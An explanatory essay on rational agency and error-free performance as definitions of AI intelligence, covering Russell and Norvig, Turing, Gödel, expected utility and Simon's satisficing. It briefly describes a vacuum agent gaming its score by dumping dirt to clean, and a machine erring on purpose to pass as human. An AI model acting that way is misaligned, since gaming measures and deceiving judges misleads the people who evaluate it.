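# Rational agency and error-free performance as definitions of intelligence in AI

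## What rational action and error-free performance mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have judged their machines by two standards. One is rational agency, which means choosing the action with the best expected result, given what the machine knows. The other is error-free performance, which means always giving the correct result, according to a stated definition of correctness. The same behavior often meets both standards, as when a calculator gets every sum right. A machine can meet one standard without meeting the other when it has to act on incomplete information, or when some mistakes are much more harmful than others.

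Researchers have explicitly defined rational agency and proved theorems about it, but few have explicitly defined intelligence as the absence of error. That standard is mostly implicit in exams, in benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) and in the tradition that models thought on logic. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, perhaps came closest to stating it openly in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, he took AI to be the building of artifacts that are intelligent as measured by intelligence tests and other tests of mental ability. The score on most such tests is the number of right answers.

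### Agents, scores and averages

In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them. A person does this with eyes and hands, and a robot with cameras and motors. A program that reads keystrokes and prints characters is also an agent, and so is a clock, as a limiting case that perceives nothing. The environment of a robot vacuum cleaner is the floor, the furniture and the dirt.

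A performance measure is a rule for scoring how well an agent's behaviour turned out. Russell and Norvig want outside observers to set it, because some agents couldn't judge their own success and others would delude themselves. For a vacuum cleaner, the score might be the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, perhaps with deductions for electricity and noise. The timing of the measurement also matters, because scoring only the first hour favours a machine that starts fast and then idles.

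An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it needs some way to compare gambles. The expected value of an action is the average score over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EV(A) = Σ p(S | A) × U(S)

Here S runs over the possible outcomes, p(S | A) is the probability of S if the agent does A, and U(S) is the score of S. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, gives an example using the economists' term for this quantity, expected utility. An action leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 7 with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.5 + 6.3 = 6.8. A rational agent would prefer this action to a certain 6.5, although the certain 6.5 would turn out better one time in ten. Doyle also warns against averaging the wrong thing. For example, bicycles that fit the average rider perfectly would be a poor fit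 for a population of tall adults and short children.

### Four approaches to AI

Russell and Norvig sort definitions of AI by whether the standard is human performance or an ideal, and by whether it applies to thought or behaviour.

| | Measured against people | Measured against an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Thinking humanly | Thinking rationally |
| Behaviour | Acting humanly | Acting rationally |

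The Turing test checks whether a machine can act humanly. A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Researchers who want machines to think humanly need evidence of how people think. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for instance, compared the order and timing of steps in their General Problem Solver program with those of human subjects on the same problems. The idea of thinking rationally goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, patterns of argument that always lead from true premises to true conclusions. Acting rationally means doing whatever has the best expected result.

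The ideal of freedom from error is oldest in the logical tradition, where a reasoner does well if its beliefs are consistent and its inferences sound. Doyle objected that logic gives no guidance on which sound inferences are worth making. From "it is raining", a reasoner can validly conclude "it is raining or today is Tuesday". It can keep drawing such conclusions forever without making a mistake or doing anything useful, such as picking up an umbrella. Doyle proposed keeping logic but giving choice among alternatives, which economists had studied, as large a place in AI as inference.

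Russell and Norvig favour rational action. Correct inference is one way to arrive at a good action, but not the only one. Someone who jerks a hand off a hot stove does better than someone who first reasons about it. Doyle similarly argues that rational choice does not require calculation. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion, for example, may choose rationally without comparing alternatives, because the theory requires only that the choice be the best by the agent's preferences.

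### The rational agent and the standard model

In Russell and Norvig's definition, an ideal rational agent takes, for every possible history of perceptions, the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given the evidence in that history and whatever knowledge its designers built in. What is rational therefore depends on the measure, on what the agent has perceived, on what it already knows and on the actions open to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a compact form that it derives from Russell's work:

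f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E, U)

The function f is the agent's complete policy, which assigns an action to each history of perceptions. E is the class of environments the agent may face, U is the performance measure, and V is the expected score of f in those environments. The perfectly rational agent is the f with the highest V. No machine has the computing power to find this f in a complex environment, and some definitions account for this limit. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, calls an agent rational if it selects the actions that maximise a performance metric given the information available and its capacity to process that information.

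People supply the objective and the machine optimises it. Russell and Norvig came to call this the standard model, and they also find it well outside AI. Engineers build controllers that minimise a cost, statisticians choose decision rules that minimise a loss, and economists describe consumers who maximise utility. Russell later argued that the model is the wrong basis for very capable machines. An agent in the standard model is rational only relative to the measure it has. Molina's examples are a self-driving car scored on travel time and an investment adviser scored on profit. If the car's designers add comfort and tolls to its score, a different route may become the rational one, even on the same roads.

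### Rationality, omniscience and perfection

Russell and Norvig illustrate the limits of the definition with an accident. A man on the Champs-Élysées sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross, but a cargo door falls off an airliner passing at 33,000 feet and crushes him. They argue that crossing was rational, since such crossings usually succeed and he could not have foreseen the door. A pedestrian who could detect falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational. An omniscient agent would know the actual outcome of each action, but nobody can build one, so no designer can make a machine that always does what turns out best.

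The online study notes *Intelligent Agents* reproduce the textbook's later wording: "Rationality maximizes expected performance, while perfection maximizes actual performance." This does not excuse carelessness, because acting rationally includes gathering information. A pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking is not acting rationally just because he saw no lorry. Crossing without looking is too risky, and he could have looked first, which had a higher expected value.

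Judging a machine by rational action and by error-free performance can lead to different conclusions, as Russell and Norvig's example of a clock shows. The clock's owner carries it from California to Australia, where it continues to show Californian time. If a clock is required to show local time, this one is always wrong there, but Russell and Norvig count it as rational because it cannot perceive the move. If the maker had foreseen the trip and built in the adjustment, the clock would be right throughout, but they would credit the intelligence to the maker.

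A machine that looks up every action in a table is a harder case for anyone who ties intelligence to correct results. If the table is right, the machine never makes a mistake. Russell and Norvig concede that such a machine does what its designers want, and they think it is too easy to simply declare that it cannot be intelligent. Their objections are largely practical. For chess alone the table would need about 35^100 entries, no designer could fill it in, and the machine could not handle any unexpected change in its environment.

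### Errors need a specification

A result is an error only relative to a specification, a statement of what counts as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner, who writes that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". A blueprint is a specification, so one corrects a building that doesn't match it, whereas one corrects a description of an existing coastline if it doesn't match the coast.

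Russell and Norvig give the example of the square-root key on a calculator. For a positive number x, the calculator should display a positive number z whose square equals x, to an accuracy of about 15 decimal places. Without this tolerance, every calculator would give a wrong answer for the square root of 2, which has infinitely many decimals. With it, a few lines of code meet the specification. Because the task involves no uncertainty, correct behaviour and rational behaviour are the same.

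Most specifications are less tidy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an app for people who want to stop annoying calls from call centres. Its specification might require it to keep a blacklist of numbers, update the list every few days and block any call from a number on it. If a call centre rings from a new number the day after an update, the app meets its specification but still lets the unwanted call through. The fault is a mismatch between what people wanted and what the designers wrote down. Programmers also use the word "error" for contradictory requirements, code that departs from the requirements, and hardware that breaks while running good code.

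Even with a good specification, it is hard to establish that a program never errs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain, since testers try only some of the possible inputs. Mathematical proof can cover all of them. But *The Specification Spectrum*, a post from Imperial College London about AI-written code, points out that a proof first needs a complete formal specification, which for a messy real application is often harder to write than the program.

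### Bad decisions and bad luck

A decision may end badly because of poor judgment or bad luck. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, whose views appear in Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022), judges a decision by how well someone weighed the likelihoods and benefits of the alternatives. Good decisions raise the chance of a good outcome but don't guarantee it. A bad decision can also end well, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

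People find this distinction hard to apply. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 1988 experiment, with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure.

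The decision was the same in both versions, and it looks sound. If the five extra years go to those who survive surgery, the operation offers 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 expected years, compared with 10 without it, not counting the relief from pain. Outcomes can be useful evidence when a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, but these participants had all the relevant facts. Most thought the outcome should count, but even those who thought it should not gave lower ratings after a failure.

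### A treatment decision with unequal mistakes

Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain illness and that a doctor cannot tell which patients have it. Leaving an ill patient untreated does 100 units of harm, and treating a healthy patient does 5. Treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one untreated does no harm. If the doctor never treats, 10% of the decisions are errors and the mean harm per patient is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. If the doctor always treats, 90% of the decisions are errors, nine times as many, but the mean harm is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 units, less than half as much.

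Now add a free test that gives the wrong result for one patient in ten, whether ill or healthy, and let the doctor treat only those who test positive. Out of 1,000 patients:

| Policy | Ill and untreated | Healthy and treated | Share of errors | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 100 | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Always treat | 0 | 900 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Treat on a positive test | 10 | 90 | 10% | 1.45 |

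Using the test cuts the harm from 10 to 1.45 but gives the same error rate as never treating, so someone who counted only errors would see no reason to use it.

Suppose that leaving an ill patient untreated has a loss of 100 and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 5. If a patient's chance of being ill is p, the expected loss is 100p without treatment and 5(1 − p) with it. A doctor who minimizes expected loss therefore treats when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, while a doctor who minimizes errors treats only when p is above 50%. The two standards lead to opposite decisions for every patient between those thresholds. They always agree if both mistakes have the same loss, because the average loss is then the error rate times a constant.

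A defender of error-free performance could fairly reply that the specification was wrong. If it had required doctors to treat everyone whose chance of illness exceeds 1 in 21, the doctor who has no test and always treats would make no errors. But nobody could have found the figure of 1 in 21 without first working out the expected costs.

### Why the choice of standard matters for safety

The choice of standard affects where people look for danger. Engineers who think of a machine as a source of correct results look for faults and try to remove them with tests, proofs and human checks. Those who think of it as an agent pursuing a goal also worry that it may work exactly as designed towards the wrong goal. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner scored on the dirt it collects, which can raise its score by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and cleaning it up. Specifications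 can fail people in a similar way. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) recalls that on October 5, 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack because its designers had not foreseen that the rising moon would reflect the radar signals. Smith argues that a proof of correctness gives no assurance that a program will do what people intend, and that it is unclear whether the intention that counts should be that of the technician, who has to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one, or that of the public, who want peace.

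## Correct answers as the measure of intelligence, 1921 to 1950

Psychologists scored intelligence by correct answers before electronic computers existed. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a symposium in which psychologists explained how they defined intelligence and how tests could measure it. Thorndike defined intellect there as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". This is close to the standard of error-free performance, but a power comes in degrees, and Thorndike did not expect anyone to be right every time.

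Thorndike did not expect anyone to be equally good at everything. The child who is best of a thousand at multiplying two-digit numbers mentally will not also be the best at verbal puzzles. He therefore wanted testers to sample many kinds of material and mental operation, and he thought some of his colleagues claimed too much for their scores. He judged a score by what it could predict about other intellectual tasks. A 12-year-old's results would predict book-learning rather accurately, thinking about machines, crops or merchandise less accurately, and thinking about people perhaps less accurately still.

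In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Thurstone defined intelligence as the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction, reshape it by trying out alternatives in imagination, and carry out the result to one's own advantage as a social animal. Truth plays no part in this definition. Someone about to send an angry letter, for example, might imagine how the reader would take it and send a calmer one. Judging the letter by whether it helps its writer is closer to rational agency than to error-free performance, though Thurstone offered no performance measure and no probabilities. A test that counted only mistakes would give very high scores to people who, as Thurstone noticed, can hold back but cannot analyse, and who sometimes seem intelligent because they keep silent.

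A test with an answer key applies Thorndike's standard, even if its designers never considered it, because the key specifies which answers are right. If only right answers earn points, a blank, a one-digit slip and a wild guess that misses all score zero, and how the candidate reached an answer doesn't count. Thurstone complained that short tests taken under time pressure suit quick, practical thinkers and miss more deliberative ones. He added that nobody should call a test good without saying what it is good for.

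### Turing's lecture of 1947

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who set out the theory of the programmable computer in 1936, asked what would follow if people demanded that a machine make no mistakes. Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* dates the lecture to 20 February 1947, and *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) prints the text. The lecture was mainly about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer Turing had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

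Turing wanted ordinary calculation to be accurate. He proposed that programs should keep checking equations that ought to hold and stop the machine when one failed, and he wanted mathematicians to prove limits on the size of the errors. He had a different standard for intelligence, and was prepared to credit it to a machine that altered its own instructions and improved on them, like a pupil who adds much to what the master taught. A win at chess against an average player would not have impressed him, because he wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

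He then took up an argument against the very idea of an intelligent machine, which he later named the mathematical objection.

### The mathematical objection

The argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The reasoning, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* presents in a similar form, goes roughly like this:

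1. Take a consistent formal system S that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers.
2. Gödel showed how to write, in the language of S, a sentence G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in S".
3. Suppose S did prove G. S is strong enough to check its own proofs, so it would also prove that G is provable, which is the denial of G. S would then be inconsistent, contrary to step 1.
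4. S therefore does not prove G. Since that is exactly what G states, G is true.

An inconsistent system proves G, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, but it also proves false statements such as 0 = 1.

Critics of machine intelligence argue that a machine that produces theorems by fixed rules amounts to a formal system, so there is a true sentence G that it can never produce. They add that a person can work out that G is true, so they conclude that the person can do something the machine cannot. Adding G to the machine's axioms would make a new machine with its own unprovable sentence. Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection* (2008) traces the idea to the logician Emil Post, who had it in 1921. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known version forty years later.

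Turing preferred to work from his own theorem, which is directly about machines. Suppose a machine M answers questions about other machines, including whether a given machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. An engineer can then build a machine D that contains a copy of M. Whatever anyone asks D, it uses M to check whether D will ever answer "Yes", then gives the opposite of M's answer.

| M's reply about D | What D does | Result for M |
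|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Never answers "Yes" | Wrong |
| "No" | Answers "Yes" | Wrong |
| No reply, ever | Waits forever, so never answers "Yes" | Misses the right answer, "No" |

If M must never be wrong, only the last row is left, so M has to give no answer to some questions that have one.

In the lecture, Turing replied that machines deserved fair play. A machine could sometimes give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and others overlook the mistakes and let them try again, but a machine would probably not be given the same allowance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not claimed to be infallible.

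This reply makes the comparison between M and mathematicians fair by allowing M to make mistakes. The objection compares a machine that is not allowed to err with mathematicians who often do. If the mathematicians also had to be infallible, they too might have to leave some questions unanswered, and nobody has proved otherwise. Permission to make mistakes still does not help M with the question about D, since both of the answers it could give are wrong.

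### Gauss and the altered series

Turing returned to the point in 1948 in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory's director thought it a schoolboy's essay, and Turing never published it. In the text Copeland prints, Turing observes that the mathematical objection depends on requiring the machine to make no mistakes, and he denies that intelligence requires this. He illustrates his point with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a child.

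A teacher asked the class to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and Gauss wrote down 483 at once. He had presumably seen that the numbers rise by equal steps, so he could multiply the average of the first and last, 34.5, by the number of terms, 14. Turing then imagines a set of six such sums. The first five are regular, but the sixth is 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199, where the ninth term should have been 111. Gauss might not notice this, and his shortcut would then give 17 × 111 = 1,887 instead of the correct 1,888. Duller children who added the numbers one by one would be less likely to make this mistake.

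A teacher marking with an answer key would give Gauss five out of six and a slow, careful pupil six. Turing's example shows that a mistake can come from a better method than the one that produced the right answer, but not that better minds make more mistakes in general. Turing invented the sixth sum to catch Gauss out. If the class had sixty ordinary series to add in an hour, Gauss would probably get far more right than anyone else.

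### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing gave his fullest account of error in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. Nobody had proved, he noted, that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines, but he thought this was too quick a way to dismiss the objection based on those limits. He added that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pride in catching a machine's mistake. He also pointed out that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting all of them, and another may be cleverer.

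The paper also addresses the opposite complaint, that machines cannot make mistakes. Some people thought a judge in the test could identify a machine by its accuracy in arithmetic. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the test would make mistakes on purpose. In a sample exchange near the start of the paper, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and then gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not mention the discrepancy, so it may be a joke or a slip. If a machine gave this answer to pass as human, its arithmetic would be wrong, but it could still be choosing the best action for its goal.

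Turing thought the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed. An abstract machine cannot make this kind of error because it is a mathematical description with no physical parts. An error of conclusion happens when someone reads the machine's output as a statement and the statement is false. A machine programmed to type "0 = 1" repeatedly makes an error of conclusion each time, even though it is working as designed.

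A machine can also err through scientific induction, which means drawing general conclusions from observed cases. Turing compares this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A finite set of observations always fits more than one rule. If a machine has seen five series of numbers that rise by equal steps, "all the series rise by equal steps" fits what it has seen, and so does "only the first five do". The sixth series could prove either rule wrong, and the machine can rule out error only by drawing no conclusion. This does not prove that every learner will err, since a lucky machine might never meet an exception, and Turing wrote only that we must expect such a method to give wrong results occasionally. He also thought that learnt processes never give complete certainty, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them.

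Scholars disagree about whether learning was part of Turing's answer to the mathematical objection. Copeland thinks it was. On his reading, a mind that learns a new method of proof becomes equivalent to a different machine, so no single unprovable sentence limits it permanently. *The mathematical objection to artificial (machine) intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that Turing had in mind an enhanced machine rather than a static one. *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (2008) takes his replies to be straightforward and connects learning with Ada Lovelace's objection that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do. The 1950 paper supports this simpler reading, since its reply to the mathematical objection does not mention learning. In the 1947 lecture, however, Turing moves directly from learning to the mathematical objection.

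### Lucas's defence of the objection

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that allowing a machine to make mistakes would not let it escape his argument from Gödel's theorem. He said that a machine with inconsistent rules would assert anything, while people drop a contradiction once they notice it. He compared human inconsistencies to a machine's occasional malfunctions rather than to its normal operation. He argued that a machine that made mistakes and corrected them would still follow definite rules, so Gödel's method would yield a truth that the machine could not assert.

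This works if some rule can list the conclusions that the machine will never withdraw. A machine that may revise any of its conclusions at any time need not provide such a list. Lucas's argument also has a difficulty on the human side, because the four steps prove only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that itself. S cannot prove its own consistency, by a second theorem of Gödel's, so a person has the advantage only if they know that S is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf that if the mind runs on a formal system, the system may be too complicated for anyone to work out its sentence G. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help, and that thinking might be impossible unless people assumed their own consistency, but needing to make that assumption does not make it true.

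In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose tried to separate mathematicians' correctable slips from what they regard as unassailably true, and he based his version of the argument on the latter. But it is hard to identify what is unassailable. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Gödel drew a more limited conclusion than Lucas did. In remarks that Copeland quotes, he allowed that there might be a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it was equal, or even that all its theorems were correct.

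### Fewer errors and more intelligence

The case against requiring infallibility is strong and does not depend on the dispute over Gödel. Every mathematician makes mistakes, so anyone who calls mathematicians intelligent already accepts that an intelligent being can be wrong. It is less clear whether a machine that makes fewer mistakes is more intelligent.

Turing thought the number of mistakes mattered. In a radio talk of about 1951, which Copeland also prints, he said that an intelligent machine's output would be worth attention because it would contain more true statements than false ones. A machine that printed every possible statement would eventually print every truth, but about half its statements would be false and its verdicts would be worthless. He added that a machine would give itself away if it kept making the same sort of mistake and nobody could argue it out of doing so. On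 this view, a machine's response to correction matters as well as how often it is wrong.

Intelligence requires more than avoiding error. Turing wrote in 1950 that the choice among sound steps separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. Doyle later argued, in discussing logic, that avoiding error is not enough.

In the radio talk Turing went further and called the danger of mistakes an unavoidable consequence of the power to hit on entirely new methods. His evidence was that the most reliable people seldom find really new ones, which is plausible, but he gave no figures. He also overlooked the difference between finding an idea and accepting it. A mathematician can make many bad guesses in private and publish only those that pass checking. Turing had himself written, in a letter of about 1940 to the mathematician Max Newman that Copeland quotes, that one hits on a proof and then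 checks that it is right. But he told Newman that no single method of checking could cover every possible proof, and that choosing among methods takes intuition. A careful checker who can catch a false step within a method may therefore still be wrong to trust the method.

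## Expected utility and the limits of computation, 1944 to 1997

Turing argued that an intelligent machine may make mistakes, but he gave no rule for deciding which mistakes are worth risking. Economists had already begun to develop one. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if to maximise an expected value. Their result gave rational agency a mathematical foundation, but it ignored the time and effort that choosing requires. From the 1950s to the 1990s, Herbert Simon, I. J. Good, Stuart Russell and others tried to define rationality in a way that accounted for that time and effort.

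### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about an agent that chooses among gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with known probabilities, such as a coin toss between a cinema ticket and nothing. A sure outcome counts as a gamble too. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses the classical four axioms, which in plain words are:

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
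2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each is only a part of a larger gamble. It prefers a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C to a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C, whatever C is.

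Authors divide up these assumptions differently, and UBC's lecture notes *Utility Theory* list six. Each version implies that one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The proof uses probabilities to measure how much the agent likes things. Suppose the best outcome on offer is a theatre ticket and the worst is nothing. By continuity, some chance of the theatre ticket is as good to the agent as a sure cinema ticket. If that chance is 60%, the theatre ticket has a utility of 1, the cinema ticket 0.6 and nothing 0. By independence, a coin toss between the cinema ticket and nothing is equally good if the cinema ticket is replaced with a 60% chance of the theatre ticket, so the toss is as good as a 30% chance of the theatre ticket. The agent should therefore prefer a 35% chance of the theatre ticket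 to the toss. The expected utility of the toss is also 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the same substitution works for any other gamble.

The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it is meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. Li has checked both the existence and the uniqueness of the utilities with the proof assistant Lean. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give another formal proof and also prove the converse, that any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. These proofs put the mathematics beyond reasonable doubt, but they do not settle whether a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms.

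### The trader who pays to go round in a circle

The usual defence of transitivity is the example of a trader who prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and who will always pay £1 to exchange a painting for one she prefers. She starts with C. A dealer offers her B for C and £1, then A for B and £1, then C for A and £1. She accepts each time and ends up with the painting she started with and £3 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. No set of utilities could describe her preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

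The story gives a good reason not to have such preferences and act on them indefinitely. It doesn't prove that every rational agent has transitive preferences, since the trader could notice what was happening and stop, or could have changed her mind between trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that the axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, while much of the experimental evidence against transitivity compares people's choices at different times. It also cites work on foraging animals, whose choices can look intransitive even when they maximise food intake, because the food available now can be a clue to what will be available soon.

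### Objections to the other axioms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, completeness is more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. Someone choosing between careers in surgery and music may prefer neither without being indifferent, since an extra £100 a year for the surgeon would not decide the choice. Without continuity, an agent could care infinitely more about one thing than another. For example, it might refuse any added risk of death, however small, for any amount of money.

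In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample to the axioms, which concerns independence. In a common version, people first choose between a certain £1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, and many choose the £5 million gamble. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of £1 million, and the second choice only replaces this with an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, that shared part should make no difference, so no set of utilities fits both answers. One can conclude that these people are making a mistake, or that certainty has a value of its own that the axiom leaves out.

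Even someone who accepts all four axioms learns little from them about what an agent will do. They put no limit on what it may want. They allow it to lose nine bets in ten, provided that the tenth pays enough, so they give no support to error-free performance as a standard. (Whether very capable machines would come to satisfy the axioms, and whether that would make their goals dangerous, became a dispute much later.)

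For a machine, the most serious omission in expected utility theory is the time and effort that thinking takes. In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and every digit follows from the definition of π, so the person would have to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for this cost, but he suspected that it would lead to a paradox.

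### Simon's objection and satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), published before his work with Newell on the General Problem Solver, Simon criticized the economic model of a decision-maker who knows every possible outcome of every option and assigns each outcome a value and a probability. He found no evidence that people do, or could do, these computations in any complex choice. He wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have.

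Simon's alternative starts from an aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. The chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level, a method Simon soon called satisficing. For example, a man selling his house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. Simon expected the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that the seller may never have both offers at the same time, because he has to accept or refuse each one before the next arrives.

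Simon also thought that chess players often look for a good move rather than the best move, which the classical theory requires. They pick a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then check the opponent's replies. He tried the method on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side can be played in about 10^24 legal ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

If a chooser's standard for a satisfactory option is too high, the search could go on forever. Simon therefore suggested that the standard falls when satisfactory options are hard to find and rises when they are easy to find. The chooser may also widen the search to new options.

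Simon showed how to calculate the best level for the house. The seller should accept any offer above what he can expect to get by waiting. Suppose he has four days to sell, one offer arrives each day, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and he must sell on the fourth day. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the third day he should accept anything above $15,000. His expected price at the start of the third day is therefore $16,250, which becomes his minimum for the second day. The same calculation gives a minimum of about $16,950 for the first day and, if he follows this policy, an expected price of about $17,420.

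A seller who holds out for $15,000 until the last day can expect about $17,190, only $230 less than with the best policy. One who holds out for $19,500 can expect about $15,680. Satisficing can therefore come very close to the best policy if the seller's minimum price is reasonable.

Many economists concluded that a satisficer is just a maximiser who takes the costs of search into account. Simon answered this in the original paper. To calculate the best minimum price, the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of all future offers, which he doesn't have. He will probably start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust, without calculating any probabilities. More generally, an organism doesn't know how much effort further search would take or what it would find, so nobody can expect it to balance the two exactly. This answer works well against the claim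 that people actually do the calculation, but less well against using the calculation to judge how good a simple rule is, as in the comparison of the three sellers. Simon accepted that comparing two procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both.

Simon hoped that definitions of this kind would help people design computers. He guessed that if a computer and a person took the same comprehensive intelligence test, each would look like a genius where the other looked like a moron. Engineers now often combine satisficing with maximising. For example, they may train an image classifier to be as accurate as possible while requiring only that its running time and false-alarm rate stay within set limits.

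### Good, Russell and Wefald on the cost of thinking

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, kept the idea of maximising. He noted in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort. In 1971 he used "Type I rationality" to mean maximising expected utility, and "Type II rationality" to mean maximising it after deducting for the time and effort of deliberation. In Savage's example, a Type I agent has to compute the digit of π, while a Type II agent can guess if the computation would cost more than the agent could win.

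In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian described Type II rationality's own difficulty. The agent has to work out which deliberations are worth doing, and that also takes time. Finding the ideal sequence of calculations for a single chess move may be harder than finding the move. Adding another layer of reasoning to decide how long to spend on the first decision only creates the same problem at the next level.

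Russell and Eric Wefald looked for approximations that a program could compute in practice. Their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* proposed redefining AI as the design of agents that act optimally given their limited computing resources, according to Furcy's (1999) summary of its first chapter. Russell and Wefald treated each computation as an action with its own expected value, which is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice minus the utility lost to the time the computation takes.

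Suppose a program has calculated that move A is worth 10 points and estimates that move B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. B is worth 8 on average, so without further analysis the program would play A. If it analysed B first, half the time it would find that B is worth 12 and gain 2 points by switching, and the rest of the time it would still play A. The analysis is therefore worth 1 point on average, and the program should do it if the time it takes is worth less than that. Now suppose B is equally likely to be worth 7 or 9. The analysis would still make the program's estimate of B more accurate, but the program would play A whatever the result, so the analysis is worth nothing. A program designed only to reduce errors in its estimates would have reason to analyse B in both cases.

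In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) uses chess to explain the purpose of this kind of control. A player gains nothing by working out how to win after a stupid reply, because the opponent is unlikely to make it. People naturally ignore such lines and look at a few dozen, while a chess program may look at billions. Russell reports very good results from using the estimated value of computations to control a program's search. However, the usual shortcut is to judge one computation at a time, which may make a program stop too early when two computations are useful only together.

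### When to stop thinking

In a simple case one can calculate the best amount of thinking. Suppose that the quality of an answer after t seconds is 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) and that each second costs 2 points. The net score is

N(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) − 2t

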